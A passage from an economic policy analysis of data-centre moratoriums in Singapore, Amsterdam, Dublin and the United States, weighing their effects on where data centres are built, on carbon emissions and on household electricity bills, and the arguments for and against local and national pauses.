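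Growth inside Singapore nearly stopped. Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) puts the country's capacity in 2021 at about 1,000 MW, and Mingtiandi's *Singapore Picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in Data Centre Pilot Programme* gives the same figure for 2023. Much of the building went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. The Chinese operator GDS had a 54 MW project there, was developing another 168 MW with a Malaysian partner, and had a 28 MW project on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. These projects total 250 MW, about three times the capacity Singapore awarded to four operators, including GDS, in its pilot programme.

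Some of this would have gone to Johor anyway, because land and power are cheaper there. Building a data centre in Singapore cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, more than anywhere except Tokyo, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026).

The move may have raised carbon emissions, because Singapore makes nearly all its electricity from natural gas while Malaysia burns a lot of coal. Average emissions are roughly 0.41 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in Singapore and 0.75 in Peninsular Malaysia. On those averages, the pause raised emissions if more than about 55% of the blocked capacity (0.41 ÷ 0.75) went to Johor. Nobody has measured the share, but GDS's projects suggest it could easily have been that high.

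Local users of computing probably lost little. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel to a server 50 kilometres away and back, so a Singapore bank would hardly notice that its software ran in Johor. Companies that needed servers in Singapore itself faced some of the highest rents in the world, though rents would have been high without a pause too.

### Amsterdam and Dublin

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer froze new data centres in July 2019 because they were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. When building resumed a year later, Amsterdam allowed data centres only in certain areas, capped their total growth until 2030, and required new ones to use no more than 1.2 times the power used by their computers. In 2022 the Dutch government froze permits for the largest data centres for nine months, then confined them to two areas in the north. Amsterdam's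 one-year freeze was too short to show much. Projects that already had permits went ahead, and a data centre takes longer than a year to plan and build, so the later limits probably mattered more.

In Dublin the concern was a reliable electricity supply. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to consider whether the local grid had enough capacity before connecting a data centre. EirGrid has since signed hardly any new data-centre contracts around Dublin and did not expect to sign more before 2028. In December 2025 the regulator set terms for new data centres across the country. They must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition period, get at least 80% of their annual electricity from new Irish renewable sources.

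Data centres' electricity use kept rising during the pause because companies were still filling sites with contracts signed before the restriction. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centres used 14% of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024. Irish electricity prices also rose steeply in those years, but gas prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the price figures are very weak evidence of the pause's effect.

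### The American pauses of 2026

Maine nearly paused data-centre building before New York did. Its legislature passed a freeze on data centres larger than 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Mills favoured a pause but wanted to exempt a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided an estimated 22% of the town's tax base (Office of Governor Janet Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

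In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause for data centres of 20 MW or more. Governor Kathy Hochul left the bill unsigned and on 14 July issued a narrower executive order, covering data centres of 50 MW or more. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), state environmental officials must set aside any application that wasn't complete by 14 July until another department has finished a study of data centres' effects. Local governments can still issue their own permits, and the order exempts facilities used mainly for research, manufacturing, education or medical care. The legislature's bill was still awaiting a decision in early September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

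New York gave up little existing business, since it has not attracted the biggest data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). But companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of such centres to its grid, over a third of the state's usual summer peak demand, though some of those requests are surely speculative.

Local bans have spread much faster. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counted at least 100 in late July, and the number was close to 500 by October, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters chose tighter controls in 46 of 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026.

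Local bans on building data centres have so far stopped very little. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, in Tom's Hardware, puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to open in 2027. That leaves out companies that never applied because of a ban. Location is part of the reason, since most bans are in metropolitan areas while two thirds of new data centres are going elsewhere, according to Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*. Some bans have also been dropped. Hill County in Texas ended its pause after two weeks, when a developer sued for $100 million, and adopted a checklist for new projects instead. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes similar lawsuits in North Carolina and California.

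### Is climate the motive?

Climate is on most lists of reasons for pausing data-centre building but is seldom the main one. Hochul softened New York's targets for greenhouse gases in the same year as the pause, citing energy costs. The sponsor of an 18-month ban in Montgomery County, Maryland, spoke of the Potomac River and electricity bills. Polls don't make clear how much climate matters. Brookings reports that the most common worries are environmental harm, cost and having Big Tech nearby, but "environmental" can mean noise, water or local air pollution as well as carbon.

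The federal bill is mostly about AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026 and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June, but it has made little progress. The opening findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote technology leaders on job losses and human extinction and don't mention climate change. Construction could resume only after Congress had required federal approval of AI products and shared AI's gains with workers. New data centres would also have to avoid raising utility bills or worsening climate change, and nearby communities could refuse them.

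### Do data centres raise other people's electricity bills?

A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills, depending on what it costs to serve. Suppose a utility sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and spends $1 billion on power plants and lines, however much it sells, plus 4 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel. A data centre then buys another 1 TWh, and fuel for this costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour because the utility has to run less efficient plants.

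| | Sales | Total cost | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 10 TWh | $1.40 billion | 14.0 cents |
| With it, using spare capacity | 11 TWh | $1.45 billion | 13.2 cents |
| With it, after $200 million a year of new plants and lines | 11 TWh | $1.65 billion | 15.0 cents |

The average price falls as long as the newcomer costs less than 14 cents per kilowatt-hour to serve.

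Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that average electricity rates would have risen slightly more between 2015 and 2024 without data centres. Watten and Blanford work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies largely fund, and Bistline works for Watershed, a climate software company. Companies may build data centres where they expect cheap power, so simply comparing states could be misleading. The researchers instead used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and attract data centres, and the plan shouldn't affect today's electricity prices in other ways after allowing for population and GDP.

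They estimate that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowers household prices by 3.5%, with a margin of error from 1.4% to 12.1%, and conclude that growth between 2019 and 2024 left the average household's rate about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is probably an overestimate, because the same method applied only to 2019–24 gives an effect half as large, and comparing each state with itself over time gives almost none. The highway plan also never changes, so the method can't fully separate the effect of data centres from other lasting differences between states with many miles of highway and states with few. The safer conclusion is that data centres did not noticeably raise average household rates in those years.

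The data stop just before prices jumped in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available at times of peak demand. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024, $269.92 for the next year and about $330 after that, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Utility Dive (2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions to existing and expected data centres. In the first seven months of 2026, that cost came to $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the wholesale price of power. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more if its supplier passed on the whole amount.

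Most of that $29.4 billion is a transfer from customers to plant owners, because every plant that wins in the auction gets the higher price, including plants built decades ago. The loss to households is still real, and the higher price should encourage new plants. But New Jersey's regulators say that obstacles outside the market are slowing construction, and that investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centres will come.

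Other research suggests that the effect depends on how fast supply can grow. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average rise in rates in some counties after their first data centre arrived. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if Texas connected all 38.9 gigawatts of data centres that companies have announced for 2030. In a representative case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour. The increase would be 0.92 cents if companies could build gas plants near the data centres, though those plants would add to emissions.

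### The arguments for and against a pause

In *Time for an 18-Month Moratorium on Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticises the Montgomery County ban. The ban held up a $1.4 billion project whose developer had promised about $758 million in county taxes over 15 years. If the project opens 18 months late, the county loses about a tenth of the value of that revenue, at a discount rate of 7%. If the project moves to Virginia, the county loses all of the revenue, but a county in Virginia gains most of it. The taxes are therefore a good reason for Montgomery County to welcome data centres, but they give the country as a whole little reason to worry about the ban.

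Atkinson argues that average American electricity prices have only kept up with inflation since 2010. That fits Watten and colleagues' result, but Montgomery County is in PJM, where recent increases are large. Atkinson also trusts the big developers' commitments to pay for the extra power they need. These can cover new lines and plants, but they don't compensate other customers when scarce supply raises the price for everyone. In the Texas model, 68% of the increase comes through wholesale prices. A county ban doesn't solve this either, because a data centre across the river in Virginia draws on the same regional supply.

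Brookings thinks that local pauses won't slow data-centre building nationally, and the small amount of capacity held up so far supports this. It also thinks pauses are useful only if officials spend the time collecting information and negotiating protections for residents. That fits what happened abroad, where Singapore, Amsterdam and Ireland all set stricter terms for new data centres when they ended their restrictions. WilmerHale likewise advises developers that the rules a government writes during a pause may matter more than the pause.

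That record is also the best evidence for supporters, who say they want time for democracy to catch up with AI. But it doesn't show that governments needed to stop building to write the rules. Ohio's regulator, for example, made large data centres pay for most of the power they request, and other states could copy that rule without a freeze. The argument for stopping first is that companies bargain harder once they have a permit. The federal bill would probably stop building for much longer than any of these pauses did, because it sets no end date and its conditions cover nearly all of AI policy.

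NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supported New York's bill, says data centres raise utility bills, pollute the air and use huge amounts of fresh water. It has a point about utility bills where supply is tight, and a town that refuses a gas-powered data centre avoids the local air pollution it would cause. But carbon emissions do the same damage wherever they occur.

### Why a local pause says little about a national one

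If a county blocks a 100 MW data centre and the company builds 90 MW of it in the next county, the country loses only 10 MW. If every county blocked data centres, the company would have no other county to build in, and the country could lose nearly all of the 100 MW. The share of blocked capacity that moves elsewhere therefore falls as bans spread, so the effects of the first few hundred bans don't show how much would move if many more followed. Atkinson similarly warns that hundreds of local bans could add up to a national limit.

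A national pause would still push some building abroad, as Singapore's did. To prevent this, the federal bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. That could be quite effective at first, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but it wouldn't stop China from using its own chips.

The cost to users also grows with the size of the area where building is paused. Singapore's companies could rent servers in Johor, but in a worldwide pause everyone would compete for the existing servers. The price of computing would rise even for people who live nowhere near a planned data centre. The small losses in Singapore therefore can't be scaled up to estimate the cost of a worldwide pause.

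A wide pause could lower electricity bills more than a local one. PJM's monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centres, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centres not yet built, according to Utility Dive. One county's ban barely changes forecast demand, but a pause across the whole PJM region would lower it and could cut the price in the next auction, before any of the delayed data centres would have opened.
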